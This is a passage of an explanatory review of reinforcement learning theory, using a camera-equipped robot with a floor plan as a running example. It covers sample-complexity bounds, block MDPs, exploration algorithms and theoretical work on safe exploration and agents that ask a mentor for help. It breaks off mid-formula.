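# Replacing exploration with an abstract simulator in reinforcement learning: sample complexity and safety

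## Reinforcement learning, exploration and simulators: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions, without being shown the right moves. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and changes its behaviour to increase the total of its later scores. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, steer balloons and control fusion plasma, and in most of these cases the agent learned in a simulation. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has to explore them before it can do anything well. In a real building or hospital, exploration takes time, wears out equipment and can hurt someone, but these problems are small in a simulation. Researchers therefore also study how far prior knowledge, such as a map, can shorten exploration.

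### A robot with a floor plan

*Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (Liu, Misra and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to reach a certain room on one floor of a building. The robot can turn left, turn right and move forward. It has a camera and the floor plan, but no sensor that reports its position on the plan or the direction it is facing.

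The standard terms are easiest to learn with a simpler robot that knows its position. Suppose the floor has 1,200 squares and the robot can face four ways. A *state* is a square together with a heading, so there are S = 4,800 states. The three movements are the *actions*, so A = 3. After every action the robot receives a *reward* between 0 and 1. In this example, the reward is 1 on the step that brings the robot into the room, where it then stays, and 0 on every other step. Going from one state to the next is a *transition*. Wheels slip, so transitions involve chance, and a full description of the environment gives the probability T_h(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s at step h leads to state s′. States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not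 on how the robot got there.

The robot practises in *episodes*. Each one starts from the same state, say at the lift facing north, and lasts a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H. If H is 60, the robot makes sixty moves and then goes back to the lift. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and its *value* is the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

V^π = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

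With the reward chosen above, the value is just the probability that the robot reaches the room within sixty moves.

If the robot has no position sensor, its square and heading still determine what happens next, but it cannot measure them directly. The square and heading now form a *latent state*, and the robot receives an *observation* instead, here a camera image. There are 4,800 latent states but practically unlimited images, since the same doorway looks different at noon and at dusk.

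Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the term *block MDP* for an environment of this sort in which each observation can come from only one latent state. The images then fall into separate blocks, one for each latent state, and a function φ*, the perfect *decoder*, maps each image to the state behind it. The condition guarantees that this decoder exists, but the robot still has to learn it or something that does the same job.

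The condition is strict enough that two corridors with the same carpet and row of doors violate it, because the same image could come from either. The robot is then in a partially observable MDP, a wider class in which efficient learning is not possible in general. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the condition seems severe, but argue that efficient learning requires it whenever the reward may depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

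In the formal example, every episode starts from the same known point, so the robot knows where it is at the first step. It loses track of its position later, when a movement goes wrong and the robot doesn't detect the error.

### What the theory counts

A learning algorithm that works on average may still fail badly in a particular building. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys a stronger kind of result, which theorists call "probably approximately correct". After N episodes, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible value V*:

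V^π ≥ V* − ε

Here ε is the accuracy and δ the failure probability. For the robot, ε = 0.05 means that the learned policy reaches the room at most five percentage points less often than the best policy would. With δ = 0.01, at most one training run in a hundred produces a policy that misses this target. The number N is the *sample complexity*. It rises as ε and δ shrink, and also with the number of actions, the horizon and, above all, the number of states.

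Definitions of sample complexity vary between papers, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) counts time steps until an algorithm has an even chance of returning an optimal policy. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) counts the steps on which the agent follows a policy more than ε worse than the best. For the floor-plan problem, Liu and colleagues count episodes in the *target environment*, the real building where the robot must work. They do not count computation, so an algorithm can sweep through all 4,800 states of the floor plan any number of times without adding to the total, because the real robot does not move.

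Samples are counted this way because of the difference in cost. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the cost of simulated samples as virtually nonexistent, and recent navigation work supports this. *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained navigation policies for four physical robots on a single consumer graphics card, in roughly 30 to 50 seconds each. The policy for the four-legged robot took about 259,000 simulated steps. At one step a second, a physical robot would need three days of continuous operation to collect the same experience, and any collisions would be real. Each of the four robots then reached its goal in all five trials in a room with fixed obstacles.

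In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a cheap robot arm practise moving a cube into a tray and out again, and recorded the time and human help each attempt took. In a first session of ten minutes, the arm completed 11 attempts, six of them successful, and a person had to step in once. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds. Failures could last up to the 48-second limit, and they took up 56 per cent of the time the arm spent executing its policies. A simulator can put the cube back in its starting place without human help, but a person has to fetch a real cube that has rolled out of reach.

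Real trials are sometimes practical, though. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a small four-legged robot from about $2,200 of parts. It was sturdy enough to survive its own exploration and learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a system that learned assembly and cable-routing tasks on real hardware in 25 to 50 minutes, using automated rewards and resets. These tasks are confined to a bench or a small arena, whereas a robot learning to navigate a whole floor with people on it has far more to learn and more to collide with.

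Sample complexity is also a crude measure of the time, labor and risk that training involves. Telrandhe and Sharma object that research on robot practice usually treats all attempts as equal, whether they last 18 seconds or 48 and whether or not a person has to intervene. N likewise counts an episode in which the robot drifts harmlessly about a corridor the same as one in which it goes down the stairs. A proof that N is small therefore limits how often the robot runs, but not what happens during those runs. If every episode carries the same risk, halving N halves the expected number of accidents. But an algorithm that saves episodes by driving faster into unknown rooms may make each episode riskier, so accidents may not fall in proportion to N.

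### Strategic and random exploration

An agent that knows little has to try things whose results it cannot predict, and it can do so with or without a plan.

In the form of *random exploration* that Wagenmaker and colleagues call naive exploration, the agent follows its current best policy and occasionally perturbs the action at random. The simplest version takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ζ and a random one with probability ζ. (Textbooks call this method ε-greedy and write ε for the probability, but here ε denotes the accuracy.) *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies such methods as "blind" exploration because they choose actions without considering what the agent has yet to learn.

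*Strategic exploration* means deliberately acting to reach states the agent has little data on, even if that takes many steps. For example, a robot searching for a room keeps a record of where it has been, finds that it has never visited the far end of the east corridor, then plans a route and drives there, even though it has no evidence that the room is in that direction.

How much the exploration plan matters depends on the environment. Suppose a combination lock has 20 positions in a row, and at each position one of three actions moves the agent forward while the other two send it back to the start. A random agent has a 1 in 3²⁰ chance, about one in 3.5 billion, of opening the lock in an attempt of twenty moves. A strategic agent tries each action once in each position and remembers the result, which takes about sixty attempts. Having the random agent follow the current best policy most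 of the time does not solve this problem because, as Liu and Brunskill point out, the actions that look best for a long time in such a lock are the ones that undo the agent's progress.

On an ordinary floor, a robot without a plan for exploring can still find the room. Liu and Brunskill proved that in most grid worlds, where the agent can undo any move, a random walk tries every action in every state within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. In experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO, a common learning algorithm that explores at random, for up to five million steps on each of 155 video games and grid puzzles. It found an optimal policy in 95 of them.

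Random wandering still has two drawbacks in the floor-plan problem. First, the result for grid worlds concerns an agent that walks indefinitely, whereas this robot returns to the lift after sixty moves. Because random moves largely cancel out, it will almost never reach a room fifty moves away within one episode. Second, five million steps take minutes in a fast simulator but would take a wheeled robot months.

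Strategic exploration avoids the exponential waste, but in an environment the agent knows nothing about, the number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of states. A camera makes this harder because, as Du and colleagues note, the classical strategic algorithms need a number of interactions that grows with the number of *observed* states. A robot that treats every new image as a new place will always find the whole building unfamiliar, because it hardly ever receives the same image twice.

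### Abstract and full simulators

The floor plan and the rule that "forward" moves the robot one square unless there is a wall together form an *abstract simulator*. Given a latent state and an action, it returns the next latent state. It doesn't model observations, so it cannot produce the image the camera would take from the new square. A *full simulator* also generates observations.

Wang and colleagues used a full but modest simulator. Their robots sense distances to obstacles, which a computer can generate in bulk from the geometry of the map. One robot had a depth camera, and they converted its readings into flat laser scans before passing them to the policy. Two of their four robots also used standard software to track their position on a map made beforehand. The robot with the floor plan has neither advantage. To simulate its camera, somebody would have to model the carpets, the posters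 and the light from the windows.

Roboticists have begun to study almost exactly this task. In *FloNa*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot camera images and a floor plan with a goal marked on it, and the robot had to drive to the goal. They say this is difficult because the robot has to match the images to a line drawing, and because the drawing leaves out furniture, which leads to collisions. An episode counts as a success only if the robot ends close enough to the goal without exceeding a set number of collisions. To address both difficulties, they use a great deal of full simulation, with about 20,000 recorded journeys and 3.3 million images rendered from scans of 117 real homes and offices. *Floor Plan-Guided Visual Navigation Incorporating Depth and Directional Cues* (2025) describes a later system that estimates depth from the camera images to detect obstacles missing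 from the plan.

The word "simulator" has another use that can mislead readers of the theory. Wagenmaker and colleagues observe that theorists often use it to mean an environment that can be reset to any state on demand. A floor plan does not let anyone reset the real robot to an arbitrary point in the building, and the robot still starts every run at the lift.

### Which knowledge replaces the search

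The robot has neither a model of how its actions change its position nor a decoder that recovers its position from images, though it could in principle have both. With them, it would have almost nothing left to learn, because it could plan a route using the model and follow it.

An agent with only the decoder always knows its coordinates but has no map, so it must still explore to learn where the corridors lead. Liu and colleagues point out that, by lower bounds known since 2003, the number of trials must grow with the number of states even when the agent can decode every observation perfectly.

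The robot with the floor plan is the opposite case, since it has the map but lacks the decoder. Whether it can skip the search is less obvious, because it must learn to recognise places before it can find its position on the map. If that meant visiting every place, the plan would save nothing. TASID, an algorithm that Liu, Misra and colleagues published in 2022, avoids strategic exploration under strict assumptions about the map, when the goal is the best guaranteed result instead of the best possible one. Under these conditions, the number of real episodes it needs has no explicit dependence on the number of states.

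TASID works "without strategic exploration", but it still takes exploratory actions. To collect one piece of training data, the robot follows the policy it has learned so far up to some step and then chooses one action uniformly at random. It never deliberately heads for an unfamiliar wing of the building, but it takes one random action in every such episode, wherever the policy has taken it. If the robot is facing the top of a staircase at that step and has three actions to choose from, it will drive forward with probability one third.

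## 1998 to 2020: why learning from nothing takes trials in proportion to the number of states

An agent without a floor plan has to learn by trial where each movement leads. For a long time theorists could not say how many trials this took. They knew that Q-learning, a widely used method, converges to the best policy if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but the proof did not show how to arrange the visits or how many would be enough. In 1994 Fiechter obtained a finite bound for an agent that can return to its starting point at any time. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, removed the need for such resets with an algorithm called E3, which they had first presented in 1998.

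### Planning a route to the unknown

E3 stands for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". The agent must be able to observe its state, so suppose for now that the robot has a sensor that reports its square and heading. For every state, the robot records how often it has tried each action and where it ended up. In a state it has rarely visited, it takes the action it has tried least often there. A state counts as *known* once the robot has tried every action there often enough for the recorded frequencies to be reliable.

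When the robot arrives in a known state, it stops to plan. It builds a model of the known states, in which every transition out of the known region leads to one extra state that stands for all the unknown ones. It then uses this model to compute two policies. The exploitation policy collects as much reward as possible inside the known region. The exploration policy is computed as if the extra state gave the maximum reward and all other states gave none, which makes it the policy most likely to leave the known region within H steps. If the exploitation policy comes within ε/2 of the best possible value, the robot uses it. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy, and when it reaches an unknown state, it goes back to trying the least-used action.

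Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these policies is always worth following. Suppose the best policy for the whole floor reaches the room in 90 per cent of runs, but no policy can reach it through known states alone in more than 70 per cent. Then the best policy must pass through an unknown state in at least 20 per cent of runs. The exploration policy leaves the known region at least as often, because the robot computed it to leave as often as possible. Each departure adds at least one entry to the records, and each state needs only a fixed number of entries, so the exploration must end.

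The guarantee has the "probably approximately correct" form. With probability at least 1 − δ, E3 finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of actions that is polynomial in S, H, 1/ε, 1/δ and the largest reward. "Polynomial" means that the number grows as a fixed power of these quantities, not exponentially, but that power can still be high. In the original proof the bound grows roughly with S⁵, so doubling the size of the floor multiplies the bound by about 32. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to reduce it, and they concede that it is far too large to show that the algorithm is practical.

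As described so far, E3 also needs the best possible value as an input. In the simplest version without that input, the agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything. In a real building, it would explore the top of the stairs too, and later critics of exploration objected to this sort of behaviour.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, merged the two policies into one. Their agent starts with a fictitious model in which every action in every state earns the maximum reward, and it always follows the best policy for its current model. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fictitious entry with what it observed. A robot running R-max drives to the far end of the east corridor because its model still assigns the maximum reward to actions there. Either the policy is nearly as good as the model predicts, or the robot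 soon takes an action that it has not yet tried often enough.

Programmers had used this kind of optimism as a heuristic for years, and Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it by proving that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent attains an average reward within 2ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. Their proof also covers games against an opponent, where an agent can't explore at will because the opponent may be able to keep it away from the states it needs to learn about.

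### Why chance does not get there

Both algorithms have to plan over many steps, as the combination lock described earlier shows. Even with only two actions at each of its 20 positions, one right and one wrong, an agent that chooses at random opens it with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million per episode. At one move a second, a million episodes take about eight months. An agent that records what each action did, and prefers actions it has not tried, fails at most twenty times, because every failure rules out one of the twenty wrong moves. Adding a position to the lock doubles the expected number of episodes for the random agent but adds at most one failure for the agent that keeps records.

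Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, states the general result for agents that mostly take the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. In some MDPs, such an agent has at least a one-half probability of needing on the order of A^S exploratory steps to find a good policy. RL Theory, a set of online lecture notes, gives a similar bound of at least on the order of A^min(S, H) samples, in the worst case, for agents that gather all their data by following a policy and only then work out what to do. With three actions, sixty steps and at least sixty states, that is 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸ samples.

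These are worst cases. An ordinary floor is much easier to learn than a lock because the robot can undo a wrong turn. But an algorithm whose guarantee covers every MDP must also handle locks.

### One reward behind many doors

Strategic exploration removes the exponential cost, but the agent still has to pay for each state. Imagine a corridor with N closed doors and a reward behind one of them. Nothing on the outside of a door indicates what is behind it. Whatever order the agent chooses, the reward is equally likely to be behind the first door it opens, the second, and so on up to the last. The average number of doors it opens is therefore

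(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2,

or about N/2. For a hundred doors, that is about fifty. An agent that must find the reward with 99 per cent certainty has to be prepared to open 99 of them. No algorithm does better, because an empty room rules out one door and provides no information about the rest. If every door also has A keys and only one combination of door and key produces the reward, there are NA combinations to try and the average rises to about NA/2. A note on the wall naming the right door and key would reduce this to a single try.

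Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of argument into a theorem about MDPs. He counts the steps on which an agent acts more than ε worse than the best policy, where the value of a policy is its average reward per step over the next H steps. For any learning algorithm that is to succeed with probability 1 − δ, there is an MDP with S states and A actions in which the number of such steps is at least

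Ω( (S · A · H / ε) · ln(1/δ) ).

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". The bound is on the number of steps, so an agent that works in episodes of H steps needs at least on the order of (SA/ε) ln(1/δ) episodes. For the robot, SA alone is 14,400.

The environment in the proof resembles the corridor, but with random transitions. One state gives the full reward on every step. In each of the others, one action takes the agent to the rewarding state with a small probability, on the order of ε/H per try, and the rest leave it where it is. This probability is just large enough that an agent that doesn't know the right action loses more than ε, but so small that the agent has to try each action about H/ε times to identify the right one, and more if δ is small. This gives the factors A, H/ε and ln(1/δ). The factor S arises because the rewarding state occasionally sends the agent to another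 state at random, and the agent has to learn the right action in each state separately, since knowing it in one state doesn't help in the others.

Randomness makes the task harder, but the number of states matters even without it. Kakade also considers MDPs in which every action has a fixed result. He builds one from a series of combination locks, each H positions long. An agent has to test A actions at each of the S positions, and after a wrong move it may need up to H steps to return to where it was. It therefore needs on the order of S · A · H steps in total, and he shows that a version of R-MAX needs no more than that.

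Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, raised the lower bound for stochastic MDPs to Ω((SA/ε²) ln(S/δ)), so halving the permitted error ε quadruples the bound. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Episodic RL Revisited* (2020) cites a 2012 result in which the bound also grows with the cube of the effective horizon. The 2020 paper itself studies the episodic setting that the robot is in. The 2009 and 2012 bounds both keep the factor SA.

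### How close the algorithms come

The best upper bound that Strehl and colleagues give for R-MAX grows with S²A, while the lower bound grows with SA. S²A is the size of the full transition table, which has one probability for every combination of state, action and next state. For the robot's floor, that is about 69 million entries. The gap between the bounds matters for replacing exploration with a map because it bears on how accurate a model the agent has to learn.

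Kearns and Singh showed in a 1999 paper, summarised by Kakade, that an agent can find a near-optimal plan with a very inaccurate model. If the agent can sample any action in any state at will, the number of samples it needs of each action in each state grows only with the logarithm of S. A model built from so few samples estimates most transition probabilities as zero. Kakade could not show the same for an agent that has to travel to each state, because the order in which it visits states depends on what it has already seen.

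Delayed Q-learning closed the gap in the dependence on S. It keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and never builds a model. Strehl and colleagues put its sample complexity at about SA, ignoring logarithmic factors, though with higher powers of 1/ε and the horizon than R-MAX. So in the worst case an agent needs a number of trials proportional to the number of states, and with the right algorithm that many is enough. Langford finds the lower bound unsurprising, because an agent needs a table of size SA just to write down a policy.

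Kakade describes methods by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that draw samples from a simulator and whose sample count does not depend on S, the number of states. The sample count instead grows exponentially with the horizon, which makes it far too large for a robot that makes sixty moves.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the count, and Strehl and colleagues calculate by how much. Their agents start with an optimistic guess at the value of each action in each state, which may be too high but never too low. A floor plan could supply such guesses, since a robot forty squares from the room can't get there in ten moves. The bound for R-MAX includes only the state-action pairs whose guessed value is at least the state's true best value minus ε. The best action in each state always qualifies because its guess is never too low, so at least S pairs remain and the bound still grows with the number of states.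 The bound for Delayed Q-learning depends on the sum of the overestimates, and it falls to zero with perfect guesses. But perfect guesses require exact knowledge of how often the wheels slip, and the agent would still have to recognise which state it is in.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) studies agents that start without prior knowledge, explore before they learn their task, and must then be able to plan for any reward. An early algorithm for this problem needed about H⁵S²A/ε² samples. Later ones reduced H⁵ to H³ but kept the factor S².

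### Learning to recognise places from images

Everything so far assumes that the robot can read its state directly. With a camera instead of a position sensor, it hardly ever receives the same image twice, so it has to learn a decoder that maps images to states. Learning a good decoder requires images from all over the building, but the robot needs a decoder to find its way around and collect them.

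Liu and colleagues trace the theory of this problem to papers by Krishnamurthy and colleagues in 2016 and Jiang and colleagues in 2017. Both papers cover only environments with a simple latent structure behind the images, because solving every environment with hidden states is intractable. The resulting sample complexities depend on the number of latent states but not on the number of possible images.

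Du and colleagues, who introduced the block MDP, learned the decoder explicitly. The robot is never told its true state, so it has no correct answers to train on. Their method instead uses each image to estimate the probabilities of where the robot was one step earlier and what it did there. Two photographs of the same doorway, taken at noon and at dusk, may have few pixels in common, but these backward probabilities are the same for both. The robot estimates them by ordinary least-squares regression on its own experience, then groups together the images for which they agree. The method works only if different latent states have sufficiently different backward probabilities.

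*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) removed that condition with an algorithm called HOMER, which learns the decoder and a set of exploring policies together, one time step at a time. Once the robot has policies that together reach every latent state possible at step h − 1, HOMER extends them to step h as follows.

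1. The robot picks one of these policies at random, follows it to step h − 1 and then takes a random action. It stores the image before the action, the action, and the image after it. It does this many times.
2. It makes a second set of examples in which the later image comes from a different run, so that the two images do not belong together.
3. It trains a regression model to tell the real examples from the mismatched ones. The model cannot use the images directly. It first has to assign each image to one of N numbered bins, and it must judge from the action and the two bin numbers alone.
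4. For each bin at step h, the robot sets itself an artificial reward of 1 for ending up there, and trains a policy to earn it. The policies for all the bins join the collection, and the process repeats for step h + 1.

The bottleneck of bins acts as a decoder. If the model put two places that are reached in different ways into the same bin, it would misclassify some of the examples, so training separates them. The noon and dusk photographs of one doorway are equally plausible after any given image and action, so separating them would not improve the model's accuracy. Two different latent states can also end up in one bin if the robot reaches them in the same proportions whatever it does. This is harmless for exploration, because a policy that maximises the chance of reaching such a bin also maximises the chance of seeing each image in it, as Misra and colleagues prove.

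The robot trains a policy for each bin from the first step onwards, even though it already has good policies for step h − 1, because the best way to reach a place is not always an extension of the best way to reach a neighbouring place. For example, if three squares all lead to the door, a first move that scatters the robot over the three can be better than the move most certain to reach any one of them.

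Misra and colleagues call this collection a *policy cover*. For every latent state, it contains a policy that reaches the state with at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible probability. To learn a task, the robot runs each policy in turn, collects rewards throughout the building and uses them to compute a good policy. A policy cover for a real building would also include one for reaching the top of the stairs.

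The number of examples HOMER needs for the regression at each step is

Õ( (N⁶A³ / p³) · (N²A + ln(|Φ| H / δ)) ).

Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of bins, which must be large enough for the latent states. Φ is the set of candidate decoders the algorithm searches, and |Φ| is the size of that set. p is the probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach latent state under the policy most likely to reach it. If p is 0.01, the factor 1/p³ is a million.

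The number of possible images does not appear in this bound and may be infinite. Richer images may require a larger set of candidate decoders, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of the set's size, so the algorithm can choose among exponentially many. The number of latent states is raised to a power of up to eight, so doubling it can multiply the bound by 256. As with E3, this is an upper limit from a proof, and the algorithm may need fewer trials in practice. Misra and colleagues' main experiment used a task with high-dimensional observations in which random search finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy and outperformed both the standard methods they tried and the algorithm of Du and colleagues.

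Better algorithms may well reduce the eighth power, but they can't remove the dependence on the number of latent states. In one valid block MDP, each state always produces a single image with the state's number printed on it. The robot can decode these images without any learning, but like Kakade's agent, which sees its state, it still has to discover the right action in each one. His lower bound therefore applies to every algorithm meant to work for all block MDPs, even one given a perfect decoder. The proof depends on the right action in one state being unrelated to the right action in any other, and on the agent knowing nothing about either before it starts.

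## 2005 to 2021: the argument that exploration itself is costly and dangerous

E3 and its successors deliberately send the agent to states it knows little about. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this makes such algorithms impractical for many real machines. They were working on an autonomous helicopter, and an agent that tried to visit every poorly understood state would eventually crash it. In a chemical plant, they wrote, the same behaviour might well cause an explosion.

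Their own first crash happened during exploration, with a human pilot flying rather than a learning algorithm. The pilot was moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges to test the machine's limits, and the strain broke the rotor head apart in mid-air.

### Learning from a demonstration

Abbeel and Ng's alternative needs a teacher who can do the task, such as a pilot, but the teacher does not have to be an expert. The algorithm has four steps.

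1. The teacher performs the task a number of times. The agent records every state and action, and averages the rewards.
2. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from everything recorded so far.
3. It computes a policy that is nearly optimal for this estimated model.
4. It runs the policy on the real system several times. If the average reward is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new recordings to its data and returns to step 2.

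Every policy the agent runs is its current best attempt at the task, so it never seeks out a state just because the state is unfamiliar. It still learns from its failures. The demonstrations make the model accurate in states the teacher often visits, so the model correctly predicts how well the teacher's policy performs. The agent could have chosen that policy, so its chosen policy must perform about as well or better in the model. If the chosen policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model must be wrong about some state that policy visits, and the failed runs supply data on that state. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere.

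Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's value is at most α below the teacher's. The number of rounds is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/α, 1/δ and the largest reward. The guarantee is relative to the teacher, so the final policy may be mediocre if the teacher's is.

The bound on the number of demonstrations also still depends on the number of states, growing with S³AH⁵/α³. For the robot with the floor plan, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 4 × 10²⁹. This is an upper limit from a loose proof, and nobody would need that many in practice, but the theory does not show that a small number of demonstrations can replace exploration. The result is better for systems like the helicopter, where the next state is a linear function of known features of the current state and the controls, plus noise. For these systems, the bound grows polynomially with the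 number of state dimensions and does not depend on the number of individual states.

The safety claim is based more on experience than on proof. Abbeel and Ng had flown many dozens of policies of this kind, and none had jerked the helicopter about as the pilot did. But the algorithm learns from the runs in which its model overestimated how well a policy would perform. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut across the top of the stairs on its way to the room, the robot will try it.

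### The safety argument and its premises

The objection to exploration generalises beyond helicopters, and it depends on three premises:

- An agent with no other source of information can find out that an action is harmful only by taking it.
- Some harms cannot be undone.
- An agent that is guaranteed to end up optimal in every possible environment has to try everything.

If all three hold, an agent with such a guarantee will eventually do irreparable harm, provided that irreparable harm stays within its reach.

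*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first premise with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell beforehand which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, so any guarantee requires a further assumption about the environment or about what the agent knows.

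Most of the theory described so far conflicts with the second premise. In the floor-plan problem, a robot that falls down the stairs loses at most the reward of one episode and starts the next at the lift, undamaged. Other results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity or, in a related form, communication. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game, but in a building they hold only if somebody repairs the robot, and they don't account for injuries to anyone it falls on.

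Kakade's lower bound contained a finite version of the third premise before the general version appeared, since an agent that must succeed in every MDP has to test every action in every state.

### Why a guarantee of optimality is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped the assumption that mistakes are recoverable. They allowed any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, with no resets and no limit on the number of states. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment ν, the gap between the best possible value and the value of its policy vanishes with probability 1:

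V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and both values count only future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a pit still meets it as long as it does as well as any agent could from the bottom.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues proved that for every conceivable event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated, as a robot would be if it were locked in a cupboard where it could neither fall down the stairs nor do much else.

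The proof compares the real environment with a hypothetical one. Suppose the agent drives off the top step seven times and never again. The hypothetical environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent drives off an eighth time, and from then on gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both and misses the maximum reward in the second. It is therefore not optimal in every environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent has to keep trying as long as the opportunity recurs. If each attempt has at least a probability q of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − q)^k, which is less than 1 per cent when q = 0.01 and k = 500.

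The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Without it, an agent that received such rewards would have no reason to look for anything better. They also proved a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time.

It is less clear how much the theorem matters for an actual robot. It concerns an unlimited future and doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. It also applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible, however bizarre. It doesn't cover a robot that knows it is in an office building and will accept a policy within ε of the best after a fixed number of episodes.

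The most direct way to avoid the conclusion is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that weighs its hypotheses by probability and stops exploring. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing until some unknown time, after which it pays 1, and the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. Trying the second action at the very start is worthwhile. Once it has failed at step 100, the probability that it will never pay is 102/103, and trying it again would give up more reward than it is expected to gain. The agent may miss a better policy forever. Cohen and colleagues regard that as reasonable when exploration can be fatal, and one of them gives the example of wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never tested.

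### Asking for help

The first premise is weaker when an agent has a mentor, because the agent can learn from the mentor that an action is harmful. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor must avoid dangerous actions in practice, but need not recognise every danger.

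The key question is how often such an agent has to ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose reward at each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They assume "local generalisation", which means that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, if the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's action for situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step falls by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

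Their first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of its steps, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the next section. With L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that has asked about few of the sections guesses wrong about half the time, or about 500,000 times in a million steps. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over those steps is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

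The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to learn. The agent runs that algorithm and asks for help whenever it is about to take an action for which it has no similar example from the mentor. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

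The 2025 paper extends this to MDPs with irreversible transitions, where the agent must also earn reward. The agent's shortfall against the mentor and its number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent asks roughly 100,000 questions in a million steps if n is 2, and more than 500,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when n is large, the bound is barely better than asking at every step, and that the algorithm needs exact distances between states.

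Measuring distance is a serious obstacle for the robot with the camera, because comparing pixels is a poor way to tell whether two images show the same place. To detect when it is somewhere unfamiliar, the robot needs a way to compare images that reflects its location, which is close to the decoder it was already trying to learn.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid distances by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L, a large loss, is possible. After a long run of good rewards it expects more of them as long as nothing changes. When something unprecedented happens, it cannot exclude that the loss will follow, so its predicted value drops, and below a fixed threshold a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, with decreasing frequency, so that the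 agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that it matches or outdoes its best mentor on almost all steps in the long run. They also proved that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause a given event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

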